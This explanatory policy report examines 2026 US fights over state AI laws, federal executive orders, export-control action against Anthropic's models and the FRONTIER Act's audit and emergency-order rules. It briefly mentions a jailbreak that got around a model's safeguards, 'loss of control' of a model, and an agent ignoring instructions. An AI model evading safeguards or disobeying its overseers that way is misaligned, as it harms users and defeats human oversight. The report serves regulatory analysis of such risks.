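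The third argument is that states can try out different rules and let others learn from the results. CSIS calls states "laboratories of democracy" and recommends that Congress build on what they have tried. Most of the 14 chatbot laws of 2026 do build on those that California and New York passed in 2025. But California's had been in force only since January, so legislators elsewhere were copying its text before anyone could know much about its effects, and so far the states have mainly shown which bills can pass.

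States may also lack the expertise to run good experiments. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. The reports emphasized AI's benefits over its risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and vaguely. This suggests that state governments aren't hostile to AI, but it also raises doubts about their ability to judge the results of their experiments.

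Therapy chatbots would be a good first subject for studying the effects of differing state laws, since Illinois and Nevada restrict them tightly while Utah allows them under conditions. Researchers could compare how easily people in these states get help, how often they end up in a crisis, and whether companies offer them new products. The comparison would be imperfect because the states differ in other ways and people can get around location blocks. Utah's general AI law, which makes some professionals disclose when a customer is dealing with AI, expires on July 1, 2027, unless legislators renew it, so the state has a deadline for this kind of review.

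## What can the federal government do without a new law?

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold some grants from states with "onerous" ones. It did not suspend or repeal any state law, because a president can't do that alone.

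### Why an executive order can't override a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state law. So does a federal agency's regulation if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. An executive order is an instruction to people who work for the president. The president can use one to have Justice Department lawyers sue California, but California's attorney general doesn't work for the president and can keep enforcing the state's frontier AI law until a judge stops him.

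The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of a group of Mexican citizens because the police had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. Texas refused, and the Court sided with Texas 6–3. Bush had a better argument than Trump has on AI, since the case involved a treaty and presidents have more power in foreign affairs. The Court has let some presidential agreements with other governments override state law, but the December order doesn't rely on one.

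Congress can preempt state law with a single sentence in a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, so a judge who hears a challenge to such a state rule can apply the act. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts that act with the December order, under which the administration has to seek uniformity through lawsuits and coordination among agencies. The government has to persuade a court that each state law it challenges violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

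### The interstate commerce argument

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. They usually uphold a law that treats both alike, unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, a test the Supreme Court set in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

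The main obstacle to using this argument against AI laws is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat a lot of pork but produce almost none, so nearly all the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers estimated that compliance would add about $13, or 9.2 percent, to the cost of a pig. They argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states.

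The producers lost, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically, or almost automatically, invalid because it has large practical effects outside the state. The ruling weakens the December order's complaint that some state laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

The justices disagreed about the balancing test. Three thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four, including two of those three, thought the producers had not adequately claimed a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The other four would have let the suit continue. In total, five justices thought the producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden, and six thought courts could still weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. A challenge to an AI law could therefore succeed with strong enough facts.

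California's frontier law looks easier to defend than its pork rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, so much of the burden falls on local companies. The law also mainly requires documents, while the pork rule would have required some farmers to rebuild their barns. If complying with all three state frontier laws cost a developer $5 million a year, that would be less than 1 percent of revenue for any company subject to the heavier duties, which apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. A challenger would also need better evidence of the burden on interstate commerce than the existing cost estimates provide.

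Tennessee's law against training AI to provide emotional support is more vulnerable. If courts read it broadly, a developer in Seattle could commit a felony by training a chatbot that nobody in Tennessee ever uses. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished the pork rule from an older law that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. A chatbot company could argue that Tennessee's law has the same defect as that older law.

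### The free-speech argument against disclosure

The December order also targets state laws that make AI companies disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Free speech includes a right not to speak. Courts generally let governments require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, such as a warning on a label, but are much more skeptical when a law makes a company express an opinion.

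In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled against the part of a California law that made large social media platforms report whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and other disputed categories. The court thought this probably forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. California therefore had to meet the strictest constitutional test, and the court thought it probably could not.

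An AI developer could make a similar argument about the frontier laws. They require large developers to publish how they assess the risk of an AI catastrophe and a summary of what they found, and people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. But a plan for keeping a model from helping with nerve gas is more like a chemical plant's safety plan than a definition of hate speech. The states also let the company decide most of what goes in the plan.

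The argument is weaker against incident reports. A report that someone stole a model's weights and caused deaths with them is mostly a statement of fact, and in California it goes confidentially to a state office. A court could therefore strike down the duty to publish risk assessments and keep the reporting duty. Colorado's old impact assessments would have been more vulnerable to the argument than incident reports are, because they required companies to judge whether their own software might discriminate.

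### The Justice Department goes to court

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) is the memo that created it, dated January 9, one day before the deadline. (The department formed a separate task force in November to coordinate its own enforcement against misuse of AI, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.)

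The order does not require the Commerce Department to refer a state law to the Justice Department before the Justice Department sues. JD Supra describes a sequence of referral, lawsuit and a court order blocking the law, but the Justice Department's first case did not follow it. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Justice Department then joined the suit. Another firm, Proskauer, wrote that this appeared to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

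The Justice Department based its case on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on interstate commerce. It argued that Colorado violated that guarantee by making companies prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. In the warehouse example, the software company might respond to a selection ratio of 0.6 by adding points to women's scores, which would treat applicants differently because of their sex. It might instead drop a criterion, such as an unbroken work history, that hurts women's scores and doesn't predict who will do the job well. A duty of reasonable care doesn't obviously require adding points, so the federal argument would be stronger against a law that demanded equal results.

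The case is a poor test of that argument because, soon after the court temporarily blocked the act in April, Colorado replaced it with a law that imposes no duty to prevent discrimination.

The administration had less success in Minnesota, which banned AI "nudification" tools, used to make sexual images of real people. Only one of 198 legislators voted against the ban. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department took no side on whether to block the law temporarily, but argued that Minnesota went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

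On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban because xAI had not shown that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He did not decide the free-speech question. xAI had waited almost three months after the ban's enactment to sue. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that a company with a genuine fear of such harm would have acted sooner. He also found that the public interest "tips steeply" toward the state, CBS News reported. xAI could still win the case, but Minnesota can enforce the ban in the meantime.

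### Commerce's list and the broadband money

The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of onerous state AI laws. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws whose disclosure requirements might be unconstitutional. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the list.

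The delay matters because the order ties federal money to the list. In 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places without good service. By September 2026 the agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), expected about $21 billion to remain after it had approved the states' construction plans. Under the order, states on Commerce's list should lose access, as far as federal law allows, to "non-deployment funds", meaning money for purposes other than building networks.

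States didn't yet know how much of that money there would be. On September 3, NTIA announced another round of construction for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* noted that later guidance would still have to name the states whose AI laws made them ineligible. The new round could take up to 97 days to decide which locations qualify, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). If those steps ran consecutively from the date of the notice, they would end in June 2027. One expert put the round's cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for other uses.

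That is enough money to make a state legislature hesitate, but the threat has legal and political problems. Congress can attach conditions to grants, within limits, but an agency can add its own only with authority from Congress. Congress created BEAD to connect people to the internet, and a state's rules for hiring software have little to do with that. The order tries to link the two by requiring NTIA to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on fast networks.

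Withholding the money would also upset some of the president's allies. Senators of both parties, including Republicans Bill Cassidy and Susan Collins, had asked for guidance on how states could use the funds. In late September, Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that Commerce had repeatedly missed its own deadlines for providing it.

A less noticed part of the order could affect more programs. It tells every federal agency to consider whether it can deny discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws unless they sign a binding agreement not to enforce those laws while they receive the money. A state that signed would not have to repeal its AI law, but companies could ignore the law for the length of the grant.

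### The trade and communications commissions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. The December order directed it to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC missed its March deadline but published a proposed statement in July and took comments until the end of the month.

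Under the FTC's proposed policy statement, a company may be deceiving customers if it says or implies that its model gives the most accurate answer it can, but secretly trains it for some other goal. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary errors don't count as deception, although a company that misstates how often they occur could still be liable. The FTC also argues that a state law can't require what federal law forbids. Its main example is Colorado, where it thinks possible liability for discrimination could push developers to alter their models' results.

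Suppose the software company in the warehouse example drops unbroken work history as a criterion to protect itself under Colorado law. If it tells employers that it simply ranks applicants by past experience, it may be deceiving them. But it can avoid this by telling them what it changed, and Colorado's new law already requires developers to give employers information about their systems. A developer can therefore obey both laws by making an honest disclosure. Arnold & Porter raises this objection, but notes that the FTC could still make the looser argument that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, even if a company can comply with both.

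The FTC's statement would explain how the agency reads an existing statute. It wouldn't have the force of law, and a court could read the statute differently. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued in its comments on the proposal that the FTC can't preempt state AI laws that Congress hasn't preempted. It also argued that the proposal violates the First Amendment because the agency would be judging which AI answers are accurate enough. The FTC would probably reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. Still, the administration is objecting to state disclosure requirements while proposing a policy that would also pressure companies to make disclosures.

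The order gives the most ambitious assignment to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid FCC regulation could preempt those laws, but the agency would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models. Its main field is communication by wire and radio. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's attempt to stop states from writing their own net neutrality rules, because the agency had no authority for such a sweeping ban. A rule about how developers assess the risk of biological weapons would be even further from the FCC's usual work than net neutrality. The FCC has 90 days to start the process after Commerce publishes its list, so the delay at Commerce also pushed back the FCC's deadline.

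### Which state laws would the order spare?

Under the order, the White House's proposal to Congress should not override three kinds of state law: child safety protections, most rules on data centers and other computing infrastructure, and rules on how state governments buy and use AI. The order also allows exemptions for "other topics".

This list applies only to the proposal to Congress. The order doesn't stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. It neither names nor exempts frontier laws, but its opposition to disclosure duties applies well to them.

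### Voluntary access before release

While the administration was trying to limit state rules, it also began to take more control of the most advanced models. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), a group led by the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence agency, was to write the details.

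The order calls this arrangement voluntary and says that it creates no licensing requirement, so a developer that refused access would not violate the order. Just Security, a national security law site, argued that the president had little choice, because mandatory licensing would need either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials were still withholding the details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). The framework leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This exempts many of the strongest Chinese models,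 whose developers would have had little reason to volunteer anyway.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched three days earlier. The models became available again on July 1.

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad, but they can also affect business inside the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California can count as an export to that person's country. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the June action as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5. A company with a large public product can't easily check every user's citizenship, which is probably why the ban on foreign users also cut off Americans' access to the models.

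This power has a much firmer legal basis than either executive order, because Congress gave it to the executive branch in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act also exempts export decisions from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a letter, as it did for Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022. It is less clear that the act was meant to cover a chatbot that people use over the internet without receiving its weights. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government was using export law for a purpose it was not designed for.

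Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of users vetted by the federal government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Two episodes are not many, but a developer that saw Anthropic lose its newest models three days after launch has a strong reason to get the government's approval first. The threat of export controls can therefore make a review hard to refuse even though no law requires it.

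### Judgment without a published trigger

Case-by-case judgment has a clear advantage over a compute threshold because officials can respond to evidence that appears after a model's release. According to Transformer, the June action apparently followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak doesn't change how many operations a developer used in training, so a rule based only on compute would have treated the model the same way before and after the report.

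Officials can act on such evidence and still publish the standard they apply. In most states, drivers can look up the minimum tread depth and check their tires against it themselves. Anthropic had no equivalent number. Transformer found no formal testing process behind the decision and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Testers have found jailbreaks in nearly every major model, so having one can't be the whole standard. Without knowing what made this one worse, OpenAI and Google could not tell whether their own models might be treated the same way.

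The lack of a standard also makes it hard to judge officials' motives. The administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, and Transformer wrote that outsiders couldn't easily tell a safety decision from an attempt to hurt a company the government disliked. If Commerce had published a test and Anthropic's model had failed it, outsiders could have run the same test on a competitor's model. That would have protected Anthropic from unfair treatment and Commerce from accusations of it.

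Commerce could state what kind of evidence justifies a withdrawal, and what a developer must fix to get its model back, and still act quickly. The EU can designate models below its compute threshold, but even that power comes with a published list of the evidence that counts. A published trigger doesn't have to be a compute threshold like the one in the Biden administration's January 2025 export rule, which covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule.

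Federal control of this kind applies on top of state law, so a developer that gives the government 30 days with its model still has to obey the state frontier laws. A developer that complies with all of those laws could still have to withdraw its model if Commerce restricted it.

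## What would Congress put in place of state laws?

Unlike a president, Congress can override state AI laws outright. Its first serious attempt, a ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025, would have blocked most state rules on AI without creating any federal duties for AI companies. House Republicans put it in a large budget bill. In July, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced the 99–1 vote that removed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

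That autumn supporters tried again to put preemption in the annual defense bill. In November President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Congress left preemption out of that bill too, and Trump turned to his December executive order.

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework the order had called for, asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens and to rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new regulator. The same month, Blackburn released a draft bill that combined preemption with much more federal regulation, including a duty of care for AI developers.

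On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the first bipartisan text, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers would have had new federal duties, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a system of independent verifiers. The draft would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*.

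Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption. LawAI reports that Trahan joined him because of Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos, the model with unusual hacking ability. They argued in a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that only a law written by both parties would survive a change of government.

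The draft drew objections from the left and the right. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, feared for state laws on child safety and civil rights. LawAI's Charlie Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far but would still do more harm than good because of its effect on state law.

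Obernolte and Trahan then rewrote the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. The House referred it to two committees, and by September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action. The rewrite cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It also narrowed preemption from model development in general to three subjects. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI, welcomed that change in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the FRONTIER Act's bar on state laws has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have expired after three years.

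### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes the bill as a "national, risk-based framework" and, in the next paragraph, as a set of requirements based on the size of the developer. Whether the bill applies to a developer depends on compute, and how heavy the duties are depends on spending and revenue. Risk matters only after that, when a covered developer has to assess its models and someone has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The bill would not cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if it did badly on a test.

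The count toward 10^26 operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. If a lab trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 3 × 10^25 more on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the bill has no rule on synthetic data or distillation.

The bill is less clear than California's law about whether it covers start-ups that adapt someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as one that trained a frontier model with enough compute to meet the threshold, and its definition of that compute includes the original training run. A start-up that uses 10^22 operations to adapt an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 could count as a frontier developer. The more natural reading is that the start-up didn't train the model and so isn't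 covered, but its lawyer would want the sponsors to fix the wording.

The bill makes a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, responsible for updating the thresholds. Every two years the Under Secretary must review the figures for compute, revenue and spending, and may raise them but not lower them. This restriction fits badly with the bill's standard for the review, which is to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, allowing for advances in algorithms. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If tests in 2028 showed that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a pathogen, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them, and Congress would have to pass another law.

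Letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it protects small developers from being brought under the law by surprise. Even an increase would take effect only 180 days after publication. But small developers would have had nearly as much warning if officials could also lower the threshold after public comment, with the same delay.

### A developer with $60 million in revenue

Suppose a young AI company has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Over the past three years it earned $10 million, $20 million and $30 million, and it spent $200 million, $400 million and $600 million on AI.

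The company's revenue for the 36 months is $60 million and its AI spending is $1.2 billion. It qualifies as a "large frontier developer" under the bill, which requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. In California, New York and Illinois, the threshold is more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The company had revenue of $30 million that year, so the states' heavier duties don't apply to it.

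A federal law would mean more regulation for this company. It would have to publish a frontier AI framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the Commerce Department, and submit regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The three states require only release reports and incident reports from it.

The result is the opposite for a company with high revenue and a smaller AI budget. The three companies below are hypothetical, and each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

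| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | Heavier duties under state laws? | Tier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young AI company | $30 million | $60 million | $1.2 billion | No | Large |
| Software firm with a small lab | $600 million | $1.5 billion | $900 million | Yes | Lowest |
| Leading AI company | $6 billion | $10 billion | $15 billion | Yes | Very large |

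California currently requires the software firm to publish a framework. The FRONTIER Act would not require one, and it would stop California from requiring one.

The spending test makes more sense than revenue alone for finding companies that are building powerful models. The June draft used a $500 million revenue threshold, according to Roll Call. The new bill counts money when a company pays or owes it, even if the company's books spread the cost over several years. A developer that buys $2 billion of chips for training couldn't stay below $1 billion by spreading the cost over eight years, which would put only $750 million in any 36 months.

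The revenue test is harder to defend. Its threshold of $50 million over three years is about $1.4 million a month, which almost any lab with a popular product would exceed. Among big spenders, it exempts only labs that sell almost nothing, and the public may know least about these labs.

### What each tier would have to do

Every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The bill defines these incidents more broadly than the state laws do. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts even if nobody gets hurt, and so does losing control of a model. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so developers would need guidance on whether to report an agent that ignores an instruction for ten minutes.

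A large developer's framework would have to meet federal minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary would write within 180 days of enactment and review every year. The state laws instead let companies choose their own capability thresholds. The size of the difference would depend on the regulations. The Under Secretary could require a specific test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, or merely require each framework to have a section on the subject.

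A large developer must also hire an outside auditor each year. As in Illinois, the auditor checks only whether the developer has kept the promises in its framework.

The top tier, for very large developers, begins at $5 billion of revenue and $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months. These developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. An IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, which no state auditor has to do. The leading AI company in the table would therefore have two outside reviews, one of compliance and one of adequacy.

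The IVO would work in a fixed cycle:

1. At least every six months, it sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't hold back bad news.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. The IVO has another seven days to state whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the government its response and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

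If new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding, the IVO has seven days to report that too. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

An IVO needs access to staff and systems, and it must show that it is independent of the AI industry. That may be difficult, because the developer chooses the IVO and presumably pays it, and many people who can assess a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But victims of a disaster could hardly ever sue the IVO, because they would need clear and convincing proof that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity should persuade more firms to become IVOs despite the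 risks, but it leaves the threat of losing the license as the main deterrent to carelessness. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation. If the young AI company published its framework 30 days late, the maximum would be $30 million, or half its revenue for three years. California's maximum for a single violation is also $1 million. The bill has a separate penalty of $10,000 a day for failing to register. State attorneys general could sue under the federal law if they signed up to receive its reports, so states would keep some enforcement power even where they could no longer write rules.

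The Under Secretary's office would have to write three sets of regulations in 180 days, license a new profession and read every incident report. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the bill for establishing this office in only a single line of its definitions. The bill provides no budget for the office apart from fees to cover the cost of registration.

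### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. In the simplest version, a model passes if

B > p × H

where B is the expected benefit, p the probability of a catastrophe and H the harm it would do.

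Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected harm is 1,000 deaths. If the IVO expects medical research done with the model to save 5,000 lives, the model passes. Under a fixed risk threshold of 1 in 10,000, it would fail regardless of its benefits.

The answer also depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well. If the true probability is 1 in 100, the expected harm is 10,000 deaths and the same model fails. The benefits are just as uncertain, and the developer will usually know more about them than the IVO does. Some benefits are measured in dollars, and the bill has no rule for weighing dollars against deaths.

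Another weakness is that the comparison is all or nothing. Suppose a $5 million safeguard would cut the risk in the example from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, preventing 900 expected deaths. The model already passes the test without the safeguard, so on a literal reading the developer could decline to buy it, though most people would think it should. It would be better to judge whether each further safeguard is worth its cost, as courts often do in negligence cases. The Under Secretary could perhaps add this through the minimum requirements for frameworks.

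One argument for the test is that any decision to release a useful but risky product involves a comparison like this, and the bill at least makes it explicit. A rule that ignored benefits could block a model that would prevent more deaths than it risked. The formula is also just one way to apply the definition. An IVO could give extra weight to outcomes a society can't recover from, because the bill requires it to consider probability and magnitude but doesn't require it to multiply them.

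If a model fails, the developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations and publish a summary of the findings. The bill doesn't directly order the developer to carry out the recommendations or delay a release, although the Under Secretary may write regulations that make corrective action mandatory. If the IVO finds that the failure poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

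### Emergency orders

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. An emergency order could cover development and internal use as well as release. It could also be limited, for example to cutting off one group of users or requiring a particular safeguard.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, 2027, which takes effect at once. The Secretary should normally have given the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary may pick the hearing officer. The provisional order expires by April 15, and the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding by then to keep the restrictions in place. A final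 order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. But until a final order was issued, no court could review the provisional order, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire on April 15 without issuing a final one, the developer might never get a judge to decide whether the facts had justified it. A provisional order could last more than twice as long as the 19 days that Anthropic's models were unavailable in June 2026.

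In other respects the developer would be much better off than Anthropic was. Every order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and Congress gets a copy within three days. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop the developer from distilling a suspended model into a smaller one, even though the bill doesn't account for distillation when counting compute. An outsider who had already collected the model's outputs would be bound only if they were working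 with the developer and knew about the order.

The word "imminent" may matter less than it seems. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable and material *risk* of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Read literally, these definitions require the Secretary to find only that such a risk exists now, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning. The literal reading would let the Secretary suspend many frontier models, and the ordinary one very few. Under either reading, the Secretary, unlike the IVO, would not have to weigh the model's benefits.

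These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Had the bill been in force in June, the Commerce Department could not have cited that risk to use export controls against a model above the threshold. But a future administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as a smaller cyberattack risk or ordinary foreign policy.

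An exclusive procedure with strict conditions for its use can also make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made a similar complaint about the draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers, and considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### What states would lose and keep

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The meaning of "new" could lead to a long lawsuit.

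It might mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026, so it would survive. Or it might mean any obligation that the federal law doesn't already contain, in which case California would lose much of its law. The clause forbids states to "enforce" such laws as well as adopt them, which supports the second reading. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan also names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but judges start with the text, and some give little weight to a sponsor's summary.

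On the second reading, the bill would also leave a gap. Preemption has no separate start date, so it would apply on enactment, while many of the federal duties come later. Suppose the president signed the bill on February 1, 2027:

- The Commerce Department would have until July 31, 2027, to set up the channel for incident reports.
- Large developers would have until February 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks and hire their auditors.
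- Very large developers would have a year from the day the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. The licensing rules themselves wouldn't be due until July 31, 2027, so this deadline would probably fall in the second half of 2028 or later.

The United States might therefore go up to a year without any law requiring frontier developers to follow a published safety framework, as California law does now. Congress could avoid this gap by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the matching federal duty takes effect.

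The bill lets states keep laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems, including rules on self-harm content and age checks. Many state chatbot laws would therefore remain in force, but the parts that protect adults might not if they put duties on developers. General laws on fraud or negligence would also remain, since they don't single out AI developers.

State protection for whistleblowers would probably survive as well, because section 9 covers what developers disclose, not how they treat employees. State protection matters because the FRONTIER Act dropped the protections in the June draft. Any member of the public could report a safety incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to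 report violations. But the bill would not protect an employee who made such a report from being fired, and a company can break its framework without causing an incident.

### The bills of November and December

On November 19, 2026, two weeks after the midterms, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that leaves stricter state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, but Trahan says the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revision still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards.

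The change would matter most to companies like the software firm in the table. Under the July bill, the firm would no longer need a framework anywhere. If the revised bill keeps the same tiers, the firm would have only the lightest federal duties, but California could still enforce its own law.

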